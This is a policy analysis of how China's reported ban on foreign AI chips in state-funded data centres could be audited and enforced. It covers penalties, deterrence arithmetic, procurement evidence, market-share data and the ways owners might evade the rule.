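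These records don't always match what happened. Texas 10, a small carrier, certified that it had disposed of all its Huawei and ZTE equipment, but it had lost some and never found it. The FCC's *Order* (2026) settled the case for $10,000. The company had not claimed money for the lost items, and it cooperated once the FCC asked. A provider in Utah paid $11,000 because it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. A lost mobile-network part may be worth little, but an owner could make a lot of money by selling eight H200s and reporting them lost. Chinese auditors should therefore treat a missing accelerator as a suspected sale until the owner shows otherwise.

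In a third case, inspectors made prearranged visits on 18 November 2025 to six sites of Stealth Communications, a New York internet provider that had received $38.0 million from the programme. The company refused them entry at two sites, which by its own filings held 67 pieces of Huawei or ZTE equipment. The FCC sent a warning letter in April 2026. In May the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed a penalty of $14,000, about 0.04% of the money the company had received.

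The FCC proposed the penalty for refusing access, not for keeping banned equipment, and it can still demand repayment if the company doesn't fix the problem. The public version of the notice blacks out the company's explanation, which the FCC could not confirm. But a company with something to hide would rather pay $14,000 than let inspectors in, and six months is more than enough time to remove equipment. A Chinese rule should impose the same penalty for refusing an inspection as for having foreign chips.

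### What officials could take away

Reuters' sources described no penalties for breaking the 2025 guidance. Officials can still use a data centre's state funding as leverage, and they have some powers under procurement law.

Withholding an instalment is the simplest sanction. Suppose the 1 billion yuan project has a state grant of 100 million, and the finance bureau withholds the last 25 million until inspectors have checked the servers. If they find Nvidia chips, the bureau doesn't pay, so it doesn't have to recover the money or go to court. But this works only until the last payment, after which the owner could swap the chips.

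Demanding the grant back works for longer. Under the US programme, a carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation after a warning must repay everything it received, and the FCC can bar it from other subsidies. A Chinese city could put similar terms in its grant agreements, but it should offer the chance to correct a violation only for honest mistakes. If owners can remove hidden Nvidia servers after a warning without penalty, they have little reason to remove them earlier. Repayment also does little to deter violations if the city owns the data centre, because the money would only move between public accounts.

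The state can also withdraw cheap electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres using domestic chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the provinces offering the discount include Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and that data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. Technology companies had complained to regulators that domestic chips used more electricity. No official text seems to be available, and the reports don't establish how a province treats a site with both kinds of chip, or whether anyone checks.

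The 50% discount on electricity could save the project nearly 9 million yuan a year. If its 800 million yuan buys 400 servers, the site might draw about 5 megawatts with cooling, or 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost 17.5 million yuan at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. But the discount also gives owners a reason to lie about their chips. An owner who secretly ran Nvidia servers would use less electricity for the same work and pay half price for it. Provinces that offer the discount should therefore inspect the servers before granting it.

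### What procurement law adds

Article 77 of the Government Procurement Law punishes suppliers that provide false materials to win a contract. According to CECC's *Government Procurement Law (Chinese and English Text)*, a translation on the website of a US government commission on China, the supplier pays a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the purchase value, loses any illegal gains and can't take part in government procurement for one to three years. Its winning bid becomes invalid. In serious cases the authorities can revoke its business licence, and they can prosecute if it committed a crime. These terms come from the 2002 text, and the revision now before the legislature could change them.

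Notice 34 applies this law to suppliers that win contracts with false declaration letters. But under the interim standard, a letter that calls a Shenzhen-assembled Nvidia server domestic is probably true, so a supplier could sell these servers to a state-funded data centre and Article 77 would not apply.

The law's penalties for buyers are also mild. Under Article 76, a public buyer that hides, destroys or forges procurement documents faces a fine of between 20,000 and 100,000 yuan, although officials can also discipline the staff responsible. No article sets a penalty specifically for choosing a foreign chip, even though Article 10 requires public buyers to purchase domestic goods in most cases.

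Article 85 exempts purchases involving state security or state secrets from the law. UNESCAP's *Implementing Regulations of the Government Procurement Law of China* adds that equipment that is an integral part of a construction project falls under a separate bidding law instead, if the buyer obtains it by tender. This clearly includes a new data centre's cooling plant. Whether it includes the servers is debatable, because the building can stand without them but can't work as a data centre.

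Exclusion may hurt a supplier more than the fine. It is automatic under both the procurement law and the bidding law once officials make certain findings, according to the World Bank's *Global Directory, Exclusion Summary of China* (2021). A supplier can appeal, but otherwise can't get the exclusion shortened.

### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains:

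chance of an audit × chance of detection × penalty > gain

If auditors visit 10% of sites and a visit has a 95% chance of finding the foreign chips, the chance of getting caught is 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain from breaking the ban, the penalty has to be more than 1 / 0.095, or about 10.5, times that gain. "Penalty" here means everything the company loses when caught, including any confiscated gain.

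If Beijing sets a cost threshold, a supplier whose servers fail it could still win a 100 million yuan contract with a false declaration letter. The 20% price deduction would let its bid of 100 million tie with an honest foreign bid of 80 million, so the lie would be worth up to 20 million yuan. Deterring it would take a penalty of about 211 million yuan, but the fine under Article 77 is at most 1 million.

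Exclusion is a stronger penalty for suppliers with more government business to lose. Suppose an established supplier sells 200 million yuan of equipment a year to public buyers and keeps 10% as profit. A three-year exclusion would cost it 60 million yuan, while a small reseller set up for this one contract would lose nothing.

| Loss if caught, in million yuan | Established supplier | One-off reseller |
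|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Confiscated gain | 20 | 20 |
| Three years' exclusion | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 21 |
| Needed to deter | 211 | 211 |

The expected loss is too small to deter either supplier. With a 9.5% chance of getting caught, the established one expects to lose 7.7 million yuan and gain 20 million. If its bid were invalid and it had to take back used servers at a further cost of 30 million, its expected loss would still be only 10.5 million. Without that extra cost, auditors would have to visit about 26% of sites instead of 10% to deter this supplier.

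The result depends on the size of the gain. If competition from other bidders cut the gain from lying to 5 million yuan, the necessary penalty would fall to about 53 million. The established supplier would lose 66 million, so it would have reason to tell the truth. The reseller would lose 6 million and would still cheat. This is a serious gap, because C4ADS found that small regional resellers often handled purchases of restricted Nvidia chips. One remedy is to exclude the people behind a company as well as the company, so that they can't return under a new one. Another is to require a deposit from the reseller.

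An owner that hides its 40 old Nvidia servers avoids a 24 million yuan loss on resale, but it can be caught in any year that it keeps them. If caught, it has to repay the 100 million yuan grant and loses a year's electricity discount, about 109 million in all. The chance of being caught in a single year is 9.5%, so the expected loss for that year is 10 million, less than the loss on resale. Over five years of independent audits, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.905⁵, or 39%. That raises the expected loss to 43 million, so the owner does better to sell.

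Officials can make this owner much more likely to be caught, because they know from the removal order that the site had Nvidia servers. If inspectors visit every such site once, the chance of getting caught in the first year is 95%, and a penalty of just over 25 million yuan is enough to deter the owner. Withholding the last instalment of the grant would take away almost that much. It therefore makes sense to inspect every site with a removal order and visit the rest at random.

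These calculations assume that officials always impose the full penalty. If they did so in only one case in five, the penalty would have to be about 53 times the gain, not 10.5. Very large penalties can make officials less likely to impose them in full, because a mayor who would accept a fine of 5 million yuan for a local data centre may fight a fine of 100 million that would bankrupt it. The FCC had the power to recover all $38 million from Stealth Communications, but its first proposed penalty was $14,000. A smaller penalty can therefore deter more than a large one if officials are more willing to collect it.

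## What the evidence shows about compliance in China

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to have audited a data centre against the 2025 guidance. The public evidence consists of buyers' documents, market estimates and accounts from unnamed people. Journalists collected most of it to find out whether American export controls work, so it often omits details needed to check compliance with the Chinese rule, such as who paid for a project and when it began.

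### The Reuters review of November 2026

The largest collection of evidence is a Reuters review that AsiaOne carried on 14 November 2026. Reporters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. They found projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) built around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 processors, which the United States restricts. The projects ranged from the coastal technology hubs to remote western provinces. Universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments were among those using or planning to use the chips.

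The ventures backed by local governments are the most likely to fall under the guidance, but the story does not give their share of the 23 billion yuan or say when each one started. The total also combines planned investments, signed contracts and finished installations, and includes buildings and power systems as well as chips.

Server prices still give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for an eight-card H200 server by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. At the old price of roughly 2 million yuan, 23 billion yuan would buy 11,500 servers, or 92,000 chips. The real number is probably much lower, because the money also has to pay for buildings and some projects may never go ahead. But this estimate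 covers only the projects that the reporters found.

Some of the facilities are running and others are under construction. In the northwestern province of Gansu, a converted commercial site was expecting thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they arrived.

The review strongly suggests that the guidance did not end all planning around Nvidia chips. A year after the first report of the ban, Reuters described developers and institutions as still "advancing" projects planned around these chips. However, the review does not test compliance with the guidance, and some of these projects may have had exemptions.

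### Orders and plans older than the guidance

An earlier Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, published as NDTV's *Explained* (2025), gives more detail on individual buyers. Among its main cases and those that reporters found in 2026, few of the large ones came after the guidance.

| Date | Buyer or project | Link to the state | Nvidia chips | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
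| October 2024 | Burqin county, Xinjiang | Not stated | 100 servers with H100s or H200s | Plan |
| June 2025 | Urumqi Jiangsuan, Xinjiang | Not stated | Over 8,000 H200s and 12,000 RTX 4090s | Tender |
| June 2025 | AI institute in Hefei | State-run | 8 H200s | Tender |
| July 2025 | Company in Binhai county, Jiangsu | County-owned | 384 H200s | Tender |
| August 2025 | Air Force Medical University, Xi'an | Military | 8 H200s | Tender |
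| October 2025 | Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, Hubei | Customer is China Unicom | 128 H200 servers | Company filing |
| December 2025 | Beihang University, Beijing | Public university | "H200-level" computing, rented | Tender |
| January 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University, Xi'an | Public university | 16 H200s, rented | Contracts awarded |
| June 2026 | Jinan supercomputing centre | State centre | RTX 5090s and DGX Sparks, quantity not given | Award |
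| October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University, Xi'an | Public university | 2 H200s | Purchase |

Binhai is the clearest large case of state involvement because the county government owns the company. It issued its tender about four months before Reuters reported the guidance, so the tender is not evidence of a breach. But it wanted the 48 servers delivered by the end of 2025, and by then regulators had begun ordering projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The company may have cancelled the purchase, removed the servers after delivery, or obtained permission to keep them. It may also have ignored the regulators' order or never received one. Reuters did not report whether any supplier won the contract.

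The Urumqi plan is much larger and harder to classify. It combined about 20,000 Nvidia processors, mostly RTX 4090 gaming cards but including some H200s, with 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the project had state money, a total ban would forbid the H200s and perhaps the gaming cards too. The policy reported that summer, however, was a quota of 50% domestic chips. At four packaged chips per server, the plan had 18,000 Huawei chips, or 47% of the total, just short of the quota. An official who counted each chip's two dies separately would get 36,000, or 64%, and pass the plan.

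Burqin's 1.86 billion yuan project, with 1,000 domestic servers and 100 from Nvidia, would have easily met a 50% domestic quota. Zafar's *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip* cites a South China Morning Post report that traces the national quota to guidelines Shanghai had issued for its own computing centres the year before. A state-funded data centre with a minority of Nvidia servers may therefore have followed the policy in force when it was planned. An auditor who finds such a mixture today should check when the centre was planned before suspecting evasion.

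The October 2025 case is the most worth following up. Xiaogan Yunqi disclosed in a regulatory filing that it planned to spend 307 million yuan on a project to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, by March 2026. It filed at about the time regulators gave their first orders, and most of the installation would have come later. Whether the guidance applied depends on whether a state-owned customer's payments count as state funds. A later filing might show whether the company cancelled the order or switched to domestic chips.

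### Tenders and contracts since November 2025

Public bodies continued to seek Nvidia chips after the guidance. On 8 December 2025, Beihang University's cyberspace security school sought a supplier to rent it H200-level computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for its management school from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, nearly a year after Reuters reported the ban. The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power on Nvidia chips.

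The October purchase is the best-documented case of a public institution buying a chip named in the guidance after Reuters reported the ban, but it is weak evidence of a breach. The two chips were for a management school and were probably laboratory equipment, whereas the reported guidance covers new data-centre projects. The sale raises a much more obvious problem under US law, because the university is on an American trade blacklist.

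The purchases that Radio Free Asia and C4ADS (2026) found were also small. None of the named purchases since November 2025 resembles Binhai's order for 384 H200s.

The lack of large orders could mean that counties and their companies stopped buying, or that the available records missed their purchases. Reuters' story about the university draws on 26 procurement and corporate records and focuses on institutions with military ties, so it was not designed to find county data centres. The larger Reuters review covers ventures backed by local governments and might include some, but the published account doesn't date them. A county company that still wanted Nvidia servers would also have good reason to leave the brand out of its tender.

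### Halted projects and missing inspections

The best evidence that the guidance changed anything is still the northwestern project that its developer put on hold in the first weeks. The source in the story published by The Jakarta Post mentioned "some projects" but described only that one. The project was probably not the converted site in Gansu, because that building already existed.

Stopping a project at that stage is easy. Officials don't have to find any servers, and the developer, who hasn't yet paid for the building, knows they can refuse the next permit or payment. Making an owner unplug working H200s is much harder, and no public report identifies a site that has done so. No report up to early December 2026 seems to describe an inspection or a penalty under the guidance either.

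This silence is only weak evidence that officials have done nothing. An agency that doesn't publish a rule is unlikely to publish the punishments for breaking it, and an owner who has lost a grant may not want to advertise it. Beijing has also used unpublished instructions for a related policy. In December 2025, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* relayed a Financial Times report that several government agencies and state-owned enterprises had received a list of approved domestic AI chips. This was their first formal written guidance on the matter, but the list was not public.

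If regulators had removed foreign chips from many large sites, outsiders would probably have seen signs of it by now. Suppliers would have lost contracts, listed companies would have had to explain the losses to investors, and used servers would have come onto the market in batches. A small number of quiet removals, or a policy that mostly stops new projects, fits the available evidence better than a nationwide removal.

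### What market shares can and cannot show

The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's share of the market was 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

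Those five Chinese makers together held 47%. IDC tracks six more, and some of the remaining 19% may belong to foreign companies such as AMD, so the domestic share was between 47% and 66%. In 2025 it was 41%, based on figures Tom's Hardware reported.

The increase in the domestic share is consistent with the ban working, but it would probably have happened anyway. American export restrictions limited what Nvidia could supply, and Beijing was also holding back imports for private companies. A private firm that bought Ascend chips because it couldn't get H200s would raise the domestic share even if no state-funded data centre changed its plans.

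Nvidia's 34% share is even weaker evidence of whether state-funded sites broke the rule, because the published figures don't divide the market by type of buyer. IDC's numbers imply total shipments of about 2 million accelerators. If state-funded sites took 800,000 of them, IDC could report the same 34% whether those sites obeyed the ban or ignored it. If they obeyed it completely, all 678,000 Nvidia chips would have gone to other buyers and made up about 57% of their 1.2 million. If they ignored it and bought the same mixture as everyone else, they would have received about 272,000 Nvidia chips.

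IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share by product or say whether it included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account of the same figures. Few of the 678,000 chips can have been H200s imported with Beijing's approval, because as of 17 June, near the end of the period, the Chinese authorities had not let AI companies buy the chips that Washington had cleared, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The total could include smuggled chips or less powerful models that Nvidia can export freely.

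Those less powerful models could soon distort the market share further. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. That is more than the entire market shipped in the first half of the year. If Nvidia delivers them and IDC counts them as accelerators, Nvidia's share will jump, even if every card goes to a private company's own data centre.

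Other analysts get very different results. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's market share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted around 8% for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported just under 60% for 2025. For IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips to be 8% of the 2026 total, Chinese buyers would have to take about 8.5 million accelerators that year, and Nvidia would have to ship none after June. Either Bernstein's forecast was far too low or the two firms are measuring different things, perhaps revenue and units.

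Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of the country's data-centre market. Those statements concern what Nvidia can sell directly, and its chips can still reach Chinese data centres through resellers. Neither Nvidia's figure of zero nor IDC's 34% shows whether state-funded sites comply with the ban.

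### Why owners might evade the ban

The most basic pressure on compliance is the shortage of chips. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. SMIC's most advanced factories have little spare capacity, and Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that a global memory shortage would limit the growth of Chinese chip companies and that high-bandwidth memory would become the main bottleneck.

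The shortage may be less serious for an individual state-funded site. Replacing Binhai's 384 H200s with the same number of Ascends would take less than 0.1% of what Huawei shipped in six months. Binhai might need more Ascends to do the same work, but still only a tiny part of Huawei's output. If officials can give state projects priority, the shortage falls mainly on private companies. The ban becomes much harder to obey if Beijing builds its planned 2 trillion yuan national network at the same time, because state projects would then compete with one another for chips.

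Quality is a second reason to prefer Nvidia. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a commentary from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, described domestic chips as "neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones". The gap has narrowed for some uses. Industry analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, although Reuters reported in November that Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities.

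Software may be a bigger obstacle to compliance than the chips' speed. Zafar reports that data centres have struggled to move from Nvidia to Huawei because their programs depend on Nvidia's tools. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's current-affairs site, estimates that adapting Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could take a large team more than six months. A data centre that rents out computing can't make its customers adapt their programs. If those customers all write for Nvidia chips, an owner who installs only Huawei's Ascend chips may struggle to find customers.

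Switching to domestic chips is easier for running a finished model than for training a new one. Chinese companies already run Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 on chips from Huawei and Alibaba, and the delivery company Meituan has trained its large LongCat-2.0 model entirely on a domestic cluster. A city data centre that mostly uses an existing model to answer residents' questions therefore has a weak case for needing H200s, while a university training new models may have a stronger one.

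Owners could also satisfy the rule on paper by buying domestic chips and hardly using them. A county might do this because the grant pays for the hardware but nobody pays the programmers. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of idle domestic accelerators, so claims that the practice is widespread are hard to assess. An auditor could check one site with an electricity meter. If 128 servers that can together draw 768 kilowatts rarely draw more than 200, most of them are probably doing very little.

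### What the state controls

Officials can counter these pressures because they control most of what a state-funded data centre needs. A China Mobile manager who hid Nvidia servers would risk a great deal, because the manager depends on state money for the planned national network that Constantin described. Gansu reportedly denies its electricity discount to sites with foreign chips, so the developer of the converted site there would have to weigh thousands of Nvidia chips against a much higher power bill.

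Beijing's power to control imports has the clearest evidence behind it. In November 2026 two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland. Some H200s had already reached the mainland. By 19 August Business Standard (2026) was describing the chip as allowed into China, and another source said that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even if all ten firms approved by Washington had received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

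Import control prevents breaches of the ban without anyone opening a server, because a chip that stays in Hong Kong can't reach a county data centre on the mainland. But import control doesn't stop smuggling. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had travelled by indirect routes, and sellers were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US controls cover, for more than 20 million yuan each.

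High prices reflect how badly some buyers want Nvidia chips and give smugglers a reason to take risks, but they also benefit owners who bought early and now sell. If Xiaogan Yunqi did install its 128 H200 servers, they would be worth about 768 million yuan at the October 2026 asking price, two and a half times the whole project's budget. That figure rests on one person's account, and used machines might sell for much less. Even so, an owner ordered to remove H200s in late 2026 might make a profit by selling them, which weakens the argument that removal is too expensive.

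Together, these controls make large, open breaches by new state-funded projects unlikely. They are weaker against a few servers in a university building, chips bought before the guidance, or a local government that wants its project to succeed and doesn't ask where the hardware came from.

### Domestic chips on site, work done elsewhere

A data centre can also obey the ban while its users continue to rely on Nvidia. If it buys 1,024 Ascend accelerators and installs them all, its tender, invoices, asset register and machines will all be in order, but checking them would not reveal where its users train their models.

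Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts show how easily work can move to rented chips. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan for each of two contracts, each giving it eight H200s for seven months, partly to fine-tune AI models. The university rented 16 H200s that year but bought only two. The rent was about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, so the October price of one chip would have covered more than four and a half years of renting one at the January rate.

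Engineers on the mainland can also use the chips in Hong Kong over a network link, as The Next Web reports in *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Washington is reviewing such arrangements, and in July Nvidia cut more than half of its Asian customers from its list of approved buyers.

Beijing may be content to let public bodies use Nvidia chips remotely if its main aim is to guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese makers, since data centres still have to buy domestic chips even if they barely use them. If Beijing wants to end public bodies' dependence on American chips, auditors need to compare the hours the domestic chips were in use with what the centre and its public users spent on computing elsewhere.
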